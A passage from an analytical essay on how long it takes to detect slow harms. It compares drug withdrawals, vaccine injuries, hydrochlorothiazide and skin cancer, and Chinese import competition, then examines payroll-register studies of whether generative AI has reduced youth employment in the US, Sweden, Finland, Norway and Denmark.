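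6. Action. A regulator or company decides on a warning, a restriction or a withdrawal.

These parts overlap, so adding their lengths would overstate the total. In the earlier example, one million companion-app users supplied enough data in four months to reveal a 10% rise in hospital contacts for depression, assuming they all joined on the first day. If the number of users instead grows steadily from zero to one million over two years, the expected number of contacts after t years is 500t² (at 2 per 1,000 users a year), which reaches the required 640 after about 14 months.

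If the harm appears only from the fourth year of use, the analyst has to wait another three years. With two months for the records to arrive, a year and a half for confirmation and a year for a decision, the response comes nearly seven years after launch. Better statistics could shorten the time spent accumulating events, but not the three years the harm takes to develop.

### From first report to withdrawal

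For *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016) looked up when each of the 462 products went on sale, when someone first reported the harmful reaction, and when a country first withdrew the product.

| Median interval | All 462 products | Launched after 1960 |
|---|---|---|
| Launch to first report | 8 years | 4 years |
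| First report to first withdrawal | 6 years | 3 years |
| Launch to first withdrawal | 18 years | 10 years |

A quarter of the products were not withdrawn anywhere until at least 15 years after the first report of harm. The median delay was six years, but that figure includes many old drugs, some of which doctors were using long before regulators collected reports. Three years is therefore a fairer figure for modern medicines.

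First reports of harm came sooner for newer drugs, but this is partly because the list includes only drugs withdrawn by 2013. A drug launched in 2005 could therefore have a delay of at most eight years, compared with 48 for one launched in 1965. The cutoff should also make the time from report to withdrawal seem to shrink, yet Onakpoya and colleagues found no consistent shortening for drugs launched after 1960. They also found that quicker reports did not lead to quicker withdrawals.

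Regulators were not much faster when patients died. *Delays in the post-marketing withdrawal of drugs* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2015) examined 95 drugs withdrawn because of deaths. Of the 81 launched after 1950, 38% left the market in at least one country within a year of the first reported death, but 47% took more than two years.

When a product leaves the market also depends on the country. Only 9% of the 462 products left the market worldwide, and 39% left it in just one country.

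These medians probably understate the delay for slow and diffuse harms. The list contains only drugs whose harm somebody recognised, and for 71% of the withdrawals the best evidence was case reports. The most common reason was liver damage, which a doctor may be able to connect to a new medicine in a single patient. A drug that slightly raised the rate of heart attacks would be much less likely to be on the list.

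### The evidence on rofecoxib by 2000

Merck began selling the painkiller rofecoxib as Vioxx in May 1999, presenting it as a safer alternative to older anti-inflammatory drugs, and its sales reached $2 billion a year, according to Medical Xpress' *Adverse heart effects of rofecoxib may have been identified years earlier* (2009).

The first strong evidence of harm from rofecoxib came from VIGOR, a randomised trial that compared it with naproxen, an older painkiller. The FDA received the results in June 2000. The heart attack rates were 0.5% for rofecoxib and 0.1% for naproxen (Patadia, Schuemie and colleagues, 2018, *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?*). Either rofecoxib caused heart attacks or naproxen prevented them, and the difference was at first interpreted as a protective effect of naproxen.

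Naproxen would have had to prevent 80% of heart attacks to account for the whole fivefold difference. A later review, *Risk of cardiovascular events and rofecoxib*, combined the observational studies of naproxen and found a reduction of about 14%. With an effect of that size, rofecoxib users would still have more than four times the risk of people taking neither drug.

The review also combined the rofecoxib trials in date order. By the end of 2000 they included 52 heart attacks among 20,742 patients, with a relative risk of 2.30 (95% confidence interval 1.22 to 4.33). Another year of data barely changed the estimate. The reviewers concluded that rofecoxib should have been withdrawn several years earlier. Medical Xpress describes another analysis of trial data that also dates the association to December 2000. Both analyses were done in hindsight, and the data available in 2000 were compatible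 with anything from a slightly higher risk to a fourfold one.

Rofecoxib's label gained a warning about heart attacks and strokes in April 2002. Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004, after the APPROVe trial found more heart attacks and strokes with rofecoxib than with a placebo, a difference that naproxen could not explain. The signal had come 13 months after launch and the withdrawal came 51 months after the signal, so confirmation and action took up about four fifths of the total delay.

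*Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* (Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough idea of how much harm the delay may have caused. The APPROVe trial found 16 extra heart attacks or strokes per 1,000 patients, and more than 80 million people took rofecoxib, which would imply about 1.3 million extra events. This is probably much too high, because it assumes everyone took the drug for as long as the trial participants did, and many people take painkillers for only a few weeks.

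### Rofecoxib in old health records

Several teams have used old records to estimate when active surveillance would have raised an alarm. Brown and colleagues did this with American insurance data for drugs including rofecoxib. Of the known harms, those that surveillance caught would have been flagged after 13 to 39 months. Other reconstructions found earlier signals, but some of these are doubtful.

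Patadia and colleagues found that rofecoxib users in seven databases from Denmark, Italy and the Netherlands had 4.5 times the heart attack rate of non-users by the third quarter of 2000, a few months after people in those databases began taking the drug. In VigiBase, the World Health Organization's collection of spontaneous reports, the signal did not appear until the fourth quarter of 2004, after the drug was withdrawn. About 93% of the 2,422 heart attacks in those reports had happened before the withdrawal, but people mostly reported them afterwards.

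The four-year gap between the two sources is probably an overestimate. The VigiBase search covered acute and silent heart attacks and signs of poor blood supply on a heart tracing, but the published list of terms leaves out plain "myocardial infarction", so a report filed under that term would not have counted. This may be why the search found no reports until late 2003.

The early signal in the health records also has weaknesses. The method did not correct for confounding, and Patadia and colleagues note that the rheumatic diseases such drugs treat also raise the risk of heart disease. They also estimate that analysts at the time would have received the data six months to a year late. With that delay, the signal would have appeared in 2001, after the VIGOR results.

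*The Tell-Tale Heart* (Brownstein, Sordo and colleagues, 2007) used counts of heart attack admissions at two Boston hospitals, without data on individual drug use. It added up each month's deviation from the 1997–1998 average. The running total crossed the alarm threshold in January 2000, eight months after rofecoxib's launch, when admissions were 9.3% above expectation. From November 2000 it stayed above the threshold for 48 months, until just after the drug was withdrawn.

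The first alarm could easily have been chance. The team had set the threshold to allow one false alarm every 50 months on average, which gives about a 23% chance of at least one false alarm in the 13 months from January 1999 to January 2000.

The longer rise was real, but painkillers can hardly explain all of it. Heart attack admissions were 18.5% higher while rofecoxib was on the market. American pharmacies dispensed about 52 million prescriptions for rofecoxib and the similar drug celecoxib in 2001. If each prescription lasted a month, about 4.4 million people were taking one of the drugs at any time, or about 2% of adults. Even if these people had five times the average risk of a heart attack and the drugs doubled that risk, total heart attacks would have risen by only about 10%.

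Another likely cause is the new definition of a heart attack introduced in 2000. Sørensen and colleagues blame it for a rise in recorded heart attacks in Denmark over the same years. Brownstein and colleagues checked admissions for appendicitis, pneumonia and influenza, and abdominal aortic aneurysms, and found no matching trend. This makes a general change in who came to the hospitals less likely, but the check could not reveal a change in how doctors diagnosed heart attacks. The fall after the withdrawal supports the team's explanation, though the Danish figures also fell after 2004.

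Moslemzadeh and colleagues used British family doctors' records of rofecoxib users who had a heart attack, a stroke or heart failure. One analysis compared current with past users, and another compared different periods in the same patients' lives. The comparison of current with past users gave a signal after three years, with a relative risk of 1.46. After two years the estimate was already 1.48, but its 95% confidence interval (0.95 to 2.32) included 1. Nearly all of the third year's delay therefore came from waiting for enough data to narrow the interval.

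The comparison within patients gave a signal after two years, with a relative risk of 3.94. Its design probably exaggerated the risk. Every patient had started rofecoxib before falling ill, but the earlier periods used for comparison could include months before the first prescription. Patients were therefore more likely to be taking the drug in the later period even if it did not raise their risk.

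### The claim of three and a half years gained

Abbasi and colleagues (2025) reconstructed the rofecoxib signal in Danish records and claimed that surveillance could have detected it 3.5 years earlier. One of their designs produced a signal in the second six-month period of data (odds ratio 1.42), but a stricter cohort study produced one only in the seventh (relative risk 1.22).

The claim depends on the faster design. That design could have raised an alarm in the first year, but the evidence weakened as more patients took the drug. With all the data, its odds ratio was 1.12, and the confidence interval included 1. The team also set the threshold for a signal ad hoc and did not correct for repeated looks at the data. Nine half-yearly tests at the usual 5% level would give a false alarm almost a fifth of the time.

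The cohort's signal came two and a half years later, so by the same calculation the gain would have been about one year. A data lag of six months to a year would cancel at least half of that gain.

Early estimates also shrank in the other reconstructions.

| Data and design | First signal | Estimate then | Final estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven European databases, users against non-users | Third quarter of 2000 | 4.5 | About 2 |
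| Danish records, faster design | Second half-year | 1.42 | 1.12 |
| British records, same patients at different times | After 2 years | 3.94 | 1.83 |
| British records, current against past users | After 3 years | 1.46 | 1.18 |

The estimated risk will usually shrink somewhat after the first signal, even if the harm is real. If the true relative risk is 1.2 and the first test has a standard error of 0.15 on the log scale, the estimate must be above about 1.34 to be significant. Every signal at that stage therefore exaggerates the risk. Zhou and colleagues found the same pattern for shingles in people taking the arthritis drug adalimumab. The relative risk was 6.15 in the second quarter of 2003, soon after launch, and settled at about 2 from 2006.

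The risk may also have changed. After the 2002 warning, for example, doctors may have stopped giving rofecoxib to patients with heart disease.

Linked records could still have helped in 2001, mainly by confirming the harm that the trial had already led people to suspect. The dispute was over whether naproxen, the comparison drug, explained the trial's result. Comparing rofecoxib users with people taking other painkillers, or none, would have given evidence that did not depend on naproxen. That comparison would have needed good control of confounding to persuade people who had already attributed a randomised trial's result to naproxen.

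### Harms that came to light within a year

Doctors and regulators identified two vaccine injuries much faster. Mass vaccination with mRNA Covid-19 vaccines began in December 2020. By late April 2021, Israel's health ministry was investigating myocarditis in young men, and in June the FDA added a warning to the vaccines' information sheets. When Dai and colleagues replayed the American reports, they found that the alarm would have come between late February and April.

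Narcolepsy, a disorder that causes sudden and uncontrollable sleepiness, took somewhat longer to detect. Finland and Sweden began using Pandemrix, a swine flu vaccine, in October 2009. In August 2010, after doctors in both countries had noticed an unusual number of children and teenagers with the disorder, Finland suspended the vaccine. Studies there and in Sweden supported a link between the vaccine and narcolepsy in early 2011, and in July the European Medicines Agency restricted the vaccine's use in people under 20. Finland had acted before the link was confirmed, but the suspension did little harm because the pandemic was over.

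Nohynek and colleagues (2012) later estimated that vaccinated Finnish children and teenagers were nearly 13 times as likely to develop narcolepsy as unvaccinated ones. Their main analysis used data only up to mid-August 2010, because news coverage could have led parents and doctors to recognise more cases among vaccinated children.

Most harms from AI would be harder to recognise than the two vaccine injuries. Those injuries are rare in young people, and they followed within days or months of a recorded injection that millions received at about the same time.

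### Hydrochlorothiazide and skin cancer

Doctors have prescribed thiazide diuretics since the late 1950s, according to *The use of HCT and/or ACE inhibitors*, a German study of skin cancer around the eyes. Hydrochlorothiazide, one of the most common, lowers blood pressure but also makes skin more sensitive to sunlight. Regulators took notice of its link to skin cancer only after researchers in Denmark searched registers for drugs that might cause cancer.

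Kristensen, Friis and colleagues (2022) explain in *Identification of Drug–Cancer Associations* that spontaneous reports rarely reveal cancers caused by drugs because each type of cancer is rare and usually appears years after a person starts a drug, sometimes after they have stopped. Danish researchers therefore searched for links without first suspecting a particular drug. *Identification of Associations Between Prescribed Medications and Cancer* (2016) matched 278,485 Danish cancer patients to ten people each and compared their prescriptions since 1995 across 99 types of cancer.

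*Hydrochlorothiazide use and risk of nonmelanoma skin cancer* (Pedersen, Gaist and colleagues, 2018), a follow-up study first published online in December 2017, confirmed the association with skin cancer. The analysis ignored prescriptions from the two years before each diagnosis. The odds ratio for squamous cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, rose steadily with the total dose of hydrochlorothiazide.

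| Total dose of hydrochlorothiazide | Odds ratio |
|---|---|
| Under 10,000 mg | 1.01 |
| 10,000–24,999 mg | 1.12 |
| 25,000–49,999 mg | 1.54 |
| 50,000–74,999 mg | 2.05 |
| 100,000–149,999 mg | 3.56 |
| 200,000 mg or more | 7.38 |

Other drugs for high blood pressure showed no such association, so high blood pressure itself is unlikely to explain the result. The registers had no data on sun exposure or skin type, but sun exposure could explain the result only if it increased with the dose of this drug and not with the dose of the others.

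Regulators then acted fairly quickly. The EMA learned of the Danish findings in December 2017 and opened a formal review in January 2018, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin. In November 2018 the British medicines regulator advised doctors, in *Hydrochlorothiazide*, to warn patients and to reconsider the drug for anyone who had already had skin cancer. That advice came 32 months after the first published search. In Denmark, use of the drug fell by 44% between January 2016 and September 2020, according to *Use of hydrochlorothiazide in Denmark following publication of skin cancer risk findings* (2021).

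Most of the delay of nearly 60 years came before 1995, when Denmark had no national prescription register to search. Once the register existed, its data took some years to become useful. At 25 mg a day, a patient needs 1,000 days to reach 25,000 mg, where the risk begins to rise clearly. Adding the two years that the researchers ignored gives a little under five years, so the registers could have begun to show the association in the early 2000s. It then went undetected for roughly 15 more years, mainly because nobody ran the search. Pedersen and colleagues cite earlier hints from American studies that had linked the drug to lip cancer.

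A broad search also produces many false leads. In the 2022 update, the main analysis covered 8,373 pairs of a drug and a cancer, and 274 met the criteria for a strong association that grew with the dose. Three reviewers judged 199 of these to be probably due to bias. For example, people who had taken varenicline, which helps smokers quit, had about four times the usual odds of one type of lung cancer, presumably because they had smoked. Of the 65 associations that the reviewers could not readily attribute to bias, 19 involved drugs already known to cause cancer. Reviewers can quickly dismiss the varenicline association because it is well established that smoking causes lung cancer. They would have less background knowledge for judging, say, an association between AI tutoring and dropping out of university.

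Researchers still disagree about whether hydrochlorothiazide raises the risk of skin cancer. *The association between hydrochlorothiazide use and non-melanoma skin cancer*, a study of kidney transplant patients, describes the evidence as inconsistent. It cites a cohort with 3,870 users that showed no significant association, and a meta-analysis that found an association outside Asia. The cohort may have been too small to detect one. At average English rates, 3,870 people would have about four of these cancers a year, though older people and people in sunnier countries would have more.

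### Chinese imports and American jobs

Economic harms can take just as long to trace, even when the outcome is easy to see. US imports from China grew quickly in the 1990s and faster after China joined the World Trade Organization in December 2001. US manufacturing employment fell from about 17 million in 2000 to under 12 million in 2010. The monthly job figures showed the fall within weeks, but not how much of it was caused by imports rather than automation, recessions or changes in demand.

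Bernard, Jensen and Schott (2006) found early signs of harm from import competition in records of American factories from 1977 to 1997. Factories in industries with more imports from low-wage countries were more likely to close and grew more slowly. The harm became widely recognised after *The China Syndrome*, by Autor, Dorn and Hanson, circulated in 2012 and was published in a journal in 2013. *The China Syndrome* compared 722 local labour markets by how much their industries competed with Chinese goods. Falling American demand could have affected both imports and jobs, so the study used the growth of Chinese exports to eight other rich countries to isolate the growth in imports caused by changes in China. It attributed about a quarter of the decline in American manufacturing employment between 1990 and 2007 to Chinese competition.

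A year later, the same economists and Jae Song of the Social Security Administration used earnings records to follow individual workers. People who in 1991 worked in industries that later faced more Chinese competition earned less in total from 1992 to 2007 and were more likely to receive disability benefits.

The government held earnings records throughout this period, so data lag and a shortage of events explain little of the delay. Few economists looked for lasting local damage because many had concluded in the 1990s that trade with poor countries had only small effects on American workers, and had assumed that people who lost factory jobs would find others.

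In the United States, workers who lost their jobs to imports could petition for Trade Adjustment Assistance, which worked somewhat like a spontaneous reporting system. But *The China Syndrome* found that in the affected areas, payments for disability, retirement and medical care rose far more than payments under this programme. Most of the harm therefore appeared in records that contained no information about trade.

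The most visible policy response, tariffs on Chinese goods, came in 2018. Autor, Beck, Dorn and Hanson (2024) found that the tariffs had not increased employment in the industries they protected. By then there may also have been fewer jobs left to save, since many of the factories had closed years before.

### Comparing the cases

The dates below are approximate for the slower cases, because exposure grew gradually and researchers disagree about what counts as the first signal.

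| Harm | Exposure begins | Signal | Confirmation | Action | Start to signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myocarditis after mRNA vaccines | December 2020 | April 2021 | June 2021 | June 2021, US warning | 4 months |
| Narcolepsy after Pandemrix | October 2009 | August 2010 | Early 2011 | August 2010, Finnish suspension | 10 months |
| Heart attacks from rofecoxib | May 1999 | June 2000 | September 2004 | April 2002, warning; September 2004, withdrawal | 13 months |
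| US job losses from Chinese imports | Early 1990s | 2006 | 2012–2014 | 2018, tariffs | About 15 years |
| Skin cancer from hydrochlorothiazide | Late 1950s | 2016 | December 2017 | November 2018, UK advice | Nearly 60 years |

The cause of the delay differs from case to case. With rofecoxib, regulators already had the evidence, and the delay came from interpreting it. With American factory workers, no study had separated the effect of imports from other causes. With hydrochlorothiazide, there was at first no register, and once there was one, no one searched it. Fresher data would have made little difference in any of these three cases.

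### Delays and the life of an AI model

AI models stay in use for much shorter periods than drugs. GPT-4o was ChatGPT's main model for about 15 months, from May 2024 to August 2025, and OpenAI changed it several times under the same name. OpenAI replaced its successor, GPT-5, with GPT-5.1 after three months, and replaced GPT-5.1 with GPT-5.2 a month later.

A system as fast as the one that detected myocarditis could have produced a signal and a warning while GPT-4o was still the main model. The narcolepsy and rofecoxib signals would also have come within 15 months, but their confirmation would have come too late. None of the five signals would have come within three months.

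A late finding is least useful when the harm comes from a fault in one version of a model, such as a tendency to encourage people to stop taking their medication. By the time registers showed a rise in hospital admissions, the developer would probably have replaced that version. The finding could still help injured people claim compensation, and developers could use it to decide what to test for in the next version.

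Other harms would continue from one version to the next because they come from the way people use AI. If companion apps harm people by taking up time they would have spent with friends, a new model that is just as engaging will do the same. If firms hire fewer beginners because software drafts their letters, the version of the software matters little. Doctors who rely on AI readings may lose the same skills even as one product replaces another. An analyst can study such harms by combining years of use across versions, much as economists measured Chinese competition by industry even though the goods and factories kept changing.

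Some harms would also outlast the exposure. A graduate who missed a first job in 2025 may still earn less in 2035, whatever models employers use by then. Software inside institutions may stay in place longer than a chatbot model, and some automated benefit systems made unlawful decisions for years.

Even when all versions of a model cause the same harm, its size may change because newer models can do more of a person's work. A study that took five years to confirm job losses would measure the effect of five-year-old models and probably underestimate the effect of current ones.

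## Employment: what payroll and tax records show

Researchers have studied AI's effects more thoroughly with employment records than with any other kind of linked data. Employers report wages every month, and by mid-2026 the records covered the three and a half years since OpenAI released ChatGPT. Teams in five countries have used these records to look for the same slow harm, a shortage of jobs for young people in occupations where AI can do much of the work.

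In the United States, Brynjolfsson and colleagues use records from the payroll company ADP. Lodefalk, Löthman and colleagues (2026), in *Same Storm, Different Boats*, use Swedish employers' monthly tax declarations. Kauhanen and Rouvinen (2026), in *AI Has Not Impacted the Youth Labor Market in Finland*, repeat the American analysis with the Finnish incomes register. In Norway, Hernæs and Kostøl track private-sector jobs from 2021 onward, and Facius and Iacono (2026), in *Labor Market Consequences of Generative AI*, use registers that go back to 2015. These five studies infer a worker's exposure to AI from their occupation. Only Humlum and Vestergaard, in Denmark, asked workers whether they used a chatbot.

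| Study | Records end | Exposure measure | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: Brynjolfsson and colleagues | June 2026 | Eloundou score | Ages 22–25, two most exposed fifths of occupations against the other three | 19% gap |
| Sweden: Lodefalk and colleagues | June 2025 | DAIOE, an index built for Swedish occupations | Ages 22–25, most exposed quarter against the rest, within the same employer | 5.5% relative fall |
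| Finland: Kauhanen and Rouvinen | September 2025 | Eloundou score, Claude use | Ages 22–25 and 26–30, more against least exposed fifths, within the same firm | No fall, perhaps a small rise |
| Norway: Hernæs and Kostøl | February 2026 | Eloundou score, Claude use | Ages 21–30, most against least exposed fifth | 2% relative rise, compatible with zero |
| Norway: Facius and Iacono | March 2025 | Occupational exposure | Young workers, within the same firm | Small fall, compatible with zero |
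| Denmark: Humlum and Vestergaard | December 2024 | Survey answers | Chatbot users and workplaces that encourage use, against others | No average effect above 2% on earnings or hours |

None of the six studies finds a large fall in jobs across all ages, but they disagree about young workers. In the ADP sample, employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4% between November 2022 and June 2026, compared with 6% overall. In Norway, employment grew by 0.1% in the most exposed fifth and 0.3% in the least exposed.

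### The American gap

Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. If the exposed group had grown at the same rate as the others, it would have reached about 110% of its starting level instead of 89%. Its actual employment was therefore about 19% lower than it would have been (89/110 is about 0.81), which is the source of the 19% figure.

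On the same measure, the gap was 15% in July 2025. Earlier versions of the study reported main results of 13% and then 16%, but those figures came from a model that adjusted for shocks to individual firms. Comparing the 13% figure with the latest main result would therefore overstate how fast the gap has grown.

The gap also overstates the number of jobs lost if young people move between occupations. Someone who becomes an electrician instead of a junior programmer lowers employment in the exposed group and raises it in the comparison group. Total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the sample fell by only 1.9%.

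Brynjolfsson and colleagues attribute the gap to hiring. Young workers became less likely to leave their jobs in both groups, and the drop was at least as large in the most exposed occupations. However, they cite a California study with suggestive evidence of more layoffs among exposed graduates. Base pay changed much less than employment, but the data exclude bonuses and shares, which matter most in highly paid exposed jobs.

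Experienced workers in the same occupations show no comparable gap. This is evidence against causes that would affect a whole occupation, such as falling demand for software. It is weaker evidence against a general hiring slowdown, because people starting their careers depend on new openings much more than people who already have a job.

The study's best evidence on mechanism comes from data on how people use Claude. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower for each standard deviation increase in how far an occupation's use of Claude leaned towards automation. The association was steadily weaker for older workers, and use that complemented workers showed no such pattern. However, Anthropic collected the usage data in 2025 and 2026, after the gap had opened, so changes in who held the jobs could have affected how people used Claude in them.

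### ADP's sample and the national figures

ADP runs payroll for more than 26 million people, but the main analysis covers only 3.5 to 5 million of them, at firms that stayed in the data throughout. Firms that survive tend to grow faster than others, and the sample has too many large employers and too few shops and restaurants. If beginners had moved from large companies to start-ups, the sample would show job losses even though those workers were still employed.

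Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked their result against the American Community Survey, a large annual survey by the Census Bureau. In the ADP sample, employment of the youngest workers in the most exposed fifth fell by 13.2 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth between 2022 and 2024. In the survey, the relative fall was 2.2 points, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 5.5 points to a rise of 1.1.

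The two sources give similar results for professional, information and financial services, where the relative fall was 23 points in ADP and 21 in the survey. In education, health and public administration, however, ADP shows a relative fall of 7 points, while the survey shows a relative rise of about 25. Young people in exposed occupations may therefore have found work in hospitals and public offices that the ADP sample represents poorly.

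Part of the disagreement may come from the survey. The Census Bureau changed its method for estimating immigration, which altered the 2024 weights and made totals hard to compare between years. Counting respondents without weights raises the survey's gap from 2.2 to 4.7 points, still far below ADP's. Lee Tucker of the Census Bureau found a pattern in the same direction in government records of hiring by age and industry. Some of those trends may have begun before ChatGPT, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026).

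### Education, remote work and earlier trends

Occupations exposed to AI employ many more college graduates than unexposed ones. In the least exposed fifth, no occupation has a workforce that is more than 35% graduates, so comparing exposed with unexposed jobs largely means comparing graduate with non-graduate jobs.

When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjust for the share of graduates, the relative fall for the most exposed fifth shrinks from 18 percentage points to 9. In a second sample, of firms present since 2021, it shrinks from 19 points to 6, which could be due to chance. If the market for young graduates weakened for other reasons, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, the smaller estimates are better. But generative AI is good at what people learn from textbooks, so education may be part of the reason AI affects these jobs. Adjusting for it would then remove some of the harm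 the study is trying to measure.

Splitting the occupations by their share of graduates gives some support to each view. Where more than 70% of workers are graduates, employment of young people fell generally, with little difference by AI exposure. Where fewer than 30% are graduates, it fell in the most exposed occupations and rose in the least exposed, a pattern that a slump in graduate hiring would not produce.

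Remote work, rather than AI, could explain the drop in junior hiring in exposed jobs, because many of these jobs can be done from home, where beginners are harder to train. Peter John Lambert and Yannick Schindler found that remote work accounted for the drop. Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed their method as closely as they could with ADP data and found that AI exposure still predicted a drop. Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and job advertisements, and the two teams also defined "junior" differently.

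The evidence that fits an AI explanation least well predates ChatGPT. During the pandemic, employment of young Americans in the occupations most exposed to AI rose by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed, peaking in mid-2020. Relative employment had returned to its 2018–2019 level by November 2022 and has since fallen about 17 points further. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reasonably argue that a correction after a boom should have stopped at the old level, but this assumes that the old level was stable and that firms that had hired too many people would not then hire too few.

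Facius and Iacono tested for earlier trends by using a false, earlier date for ChatGPT's release. If AI caused the decline, a false date should produce a smaller effect than the real one, but in most age groups it produced a larger one. They conclude that at least part of the apparent decline since 2022 continues older trends.

Hernæs and Kostøl also found large employment swings in Norway before ChatGPT. Between January 2021 and October 2022, employment in the most exposed fifth swung by roughly 12% to 20% relative to the least exposed, depending on age. The swings after 2022 were no larger. With swings of this size, researchers could easily miss a real effect of a few per cent or mistake an unrelated change for one.

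### The dispute over interest rates

The US Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT was released. Higher rates discourage hiring, and Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet attribute the weak job market for young Americans to the rate increases rather than to AI.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this with a measure of how strongly employment in each occupation had responded to past rate changes. Occupations exposed to AI were less sensitive to rates on average, partly because construction is very sensitive to rates and has little exposure to AI. Adjusting for rate sensitivity left the relative fall at 18 percentage points. The measure uses data from before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods, so it may understate how much the 2022 rate increases reduced office employment. The timing is stronger evidence against the rate explanation,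 because the gap kept widening through mid-2026, after rates had stabilised and begun to fall.

In Sweden, the timing of a fall in demand for AI-exposed work can help show whether interest rates or AI caused it. The central bank, the Riksbank, first raised rates in April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT was released. A fall caused by rates should have begun that spring, and one caused by AI should have begun the following winter. Lodefalk and colleagues applied this test to 4.6 million job advertisements from Sweden's largest recruitment site.

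Job advertisements in the quarter of occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 12% relative to other occupations after the interest rate increase. They fell by about a further 6% after ChatGPT's release, but this could be due to chance (p = 0.11). Lodefalk and colleagues conclude that the general decline in advertisements since 2022 is more consistent with the effect of interest rates than with that of AI.

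The result depends heavily on the exposure index. With the Eloundou score in place of the Swedish index, the fall after the rate increase shrank to about 2%, and the fall after ChatGPT grew to about 9% and became statistically significant. The two indices put 85% of occupations in the same exposure quartile, so differences in the remaining 15% were enough to change which cause the results supported. Both effects also weakened when the analysis allowed each group of occupations to have its own trend.

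Interest rates also take time to have an effect, so a fall that began in early 2023 could be a delayed response to the rate increases of 2022. The Riksbank kept raising rates until September 2023. The test is therefore more useful for ruling out AI as the cause of a fall that began before November 2022 than for establishing the cause of a later one.

### Finland and Norway

The Finnish and Norwegian registers have the advantage of including nearly every employer. But both main studies cover only the private sector, so they would also miss workers who move into public jobs.

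Kauhanen and Rouvinen followed an average of 1.29 million workers a month. Employment of Finns aged 26 to 30 declined after 2022, but by similar amounts in exposed and unexposed occupations. When they repeated the American model that compares groups within the same firm, employment of young workers, if anything, rose slightly in the more exposed occupations. That part of the analysis covers only fairly large employers, because it included only firms with at least ten workers in an age group every month.

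The Norwegian estimate for ages 21 to 30 is a relative rise of 2%, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of about 2% to a rise of nearly 7%. The age band is wider than the American one, which could dilute an effect on the youngest. But the American estimates, falls of 18 points at ages 22 to 25 and 5 points at ages 26 to 30, would average a fall of about 10 points across the wider band. The Norwegian data are hard to reconcile with a fall of that size, unless an unrelated trend offset it.

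Employment of software developers in Norway does resemble the American pattern. It has fallen rapidly since ChatGPT's release among those aged 21 to 30, while it kept rising among those in their thirties and fifties. Employment of young customer service agents shows a milder version of this pattern. Neither occupation is large enough to move the total for the whole exposed group, whose biggest members include policy administrators, office clerks and sales representatives, so the clear signal among developers doesn't appear in data for the broad exposure groups.

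Hernæs and Kostøl point out that a correction after the pandemic boom in digital services would produce the same decline among developers. Young people avoiding jobs they expect AI to take would also produce it. Kauhanen and Rouvinen cite a Swiss study in which teenagers searched less for apprenticeships in exposed occupations after ChatGPT was released. Payroll records show only that no young person filled a job, not whether the employer stopped hiring or young people never applied.

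### Old occupation codes in Sweden

Of the five Nordic studies, only the Swedish one finds a clear decline in young workers' employment linked to occupational AI exposure within firms. The decline averages 1% over the whole period after ChatGPT's release. Half-yearly estimates stay near zero through 2023, drop to about −3% in early 2024 and reach −5.5% in the first half of 2025. Employment among workers over 50 rose 1.3%.

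The tests found earlier trends in every age group. Lodefalk and colleagues reply that the samples are so large that the tests detect even trivial differences, and that the earlier trend for young workers sloped slightly upwards, in the opposite direction to their finding. They concede that the earlier trend is a problem for workers over 50, because continuing it would predict a gain of 1.9%, more than the gain they observed.

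A more serious problem is that Swedish tax declarations do not include occupations. Those come from a separate yearly register, and the latest edition available to the team was for 2023. For 2024 and 2025, the team gave each worker the code from 2023 or earlier, so the measured decline begins when the codes stop being updated.

Old occupation codes matter little for a 45-year-old accountant, but they can be wrong for people in their early twenties, many of whom move from student jobs to professional ones within a year or two. The invented figures below assume that the share of workers in exposed occupations rises from 4% at age 20 to 20% at age 25, and that this age pattern stays the same over time.

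| Age | In exposed occupations, current codes | In exposed occupations, codes two years old |
|---|---|---|
| 22 | 8% | 4% |
| 23 | 12% | 6% |
| 24 | 16% | 8% |
| 25 | 20% | 12% |
| Average | 14% | 7.5% |

The recorded share falls by almost half even though nobody's prospects have changed. A graduate who joined a software firm in 2024 is still recorded as a shop assistant, the job they held in 2023. The error would be largest for the youngest workers, smaller for those aged 26 to 30 and close to zero for older workers, which is also the pattern Lodefalk and colleagues found.

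This misclassification seems more likely to widen the measured gap, because it moves young people out of the exposed group in the records, although the paper says it would narrow the gap. The paper also notes that few of the young people who first appeared in the register in 2023 worked in exposed occupations. That eases the concern about workers with no occupation code, whose share of the total rose from about 10% in 2023 to 20% in 2025, but not the concern about workers with an outdated code.

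The size of the raw fall in the Swedish data is another reason for doubt. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed quarter fell by 44% between October 2022 and early 2025, four times as much as it fell in the American data over a longer period. Lodefalk and colleagues acknowledge that missing codes explain part of the Swedish fall.

The Swedish 5.5% looks modest beside the American 19%, but the two are not on the same scale because of how the Swedish model handles empty cells. For this age group, about 70% of the combinations of employer, exposure group and month contain no workers. The team added one to every count before taking logarithms so that these zeros could stay in. Suppose seven of ten cells are always empty and the other three have one worker each. If one of the three loses its worker, employment falls by a third, but the average logarithm falls by only 0.07, which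 appears as a 7% decline.

To check how much the old codes matter, the team could keep everyone's occupation fixed as of 2019, follow the same age groups to mid-2021, and see whether a decline appears before ChatGPT's release. Norwegian employers, by contrast, report each worker's occupation every month.

### Danish workplaces that adopted chatbots

Comparing firms that use AI with firms that don't would avoid the problems of occupational scores. Humlum and Vestergaard could do this because they had reports from about 25,000 workers in 11 highly exposed occupations, at 7,000 workplaces, on their own chatbot use and their employer's policy.

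Chatbot users earned 9% more than similar colleagues where the employer encouraged use and 4% more where it did not. Monthly payroll records show that the whole difference existed before ChatGPT. Economists met a similar problem in the 1990s, when workers who used computers appeared to earn a premium for doing so. DiNardo and Pischke then found a similar premium for workers who used pencils.

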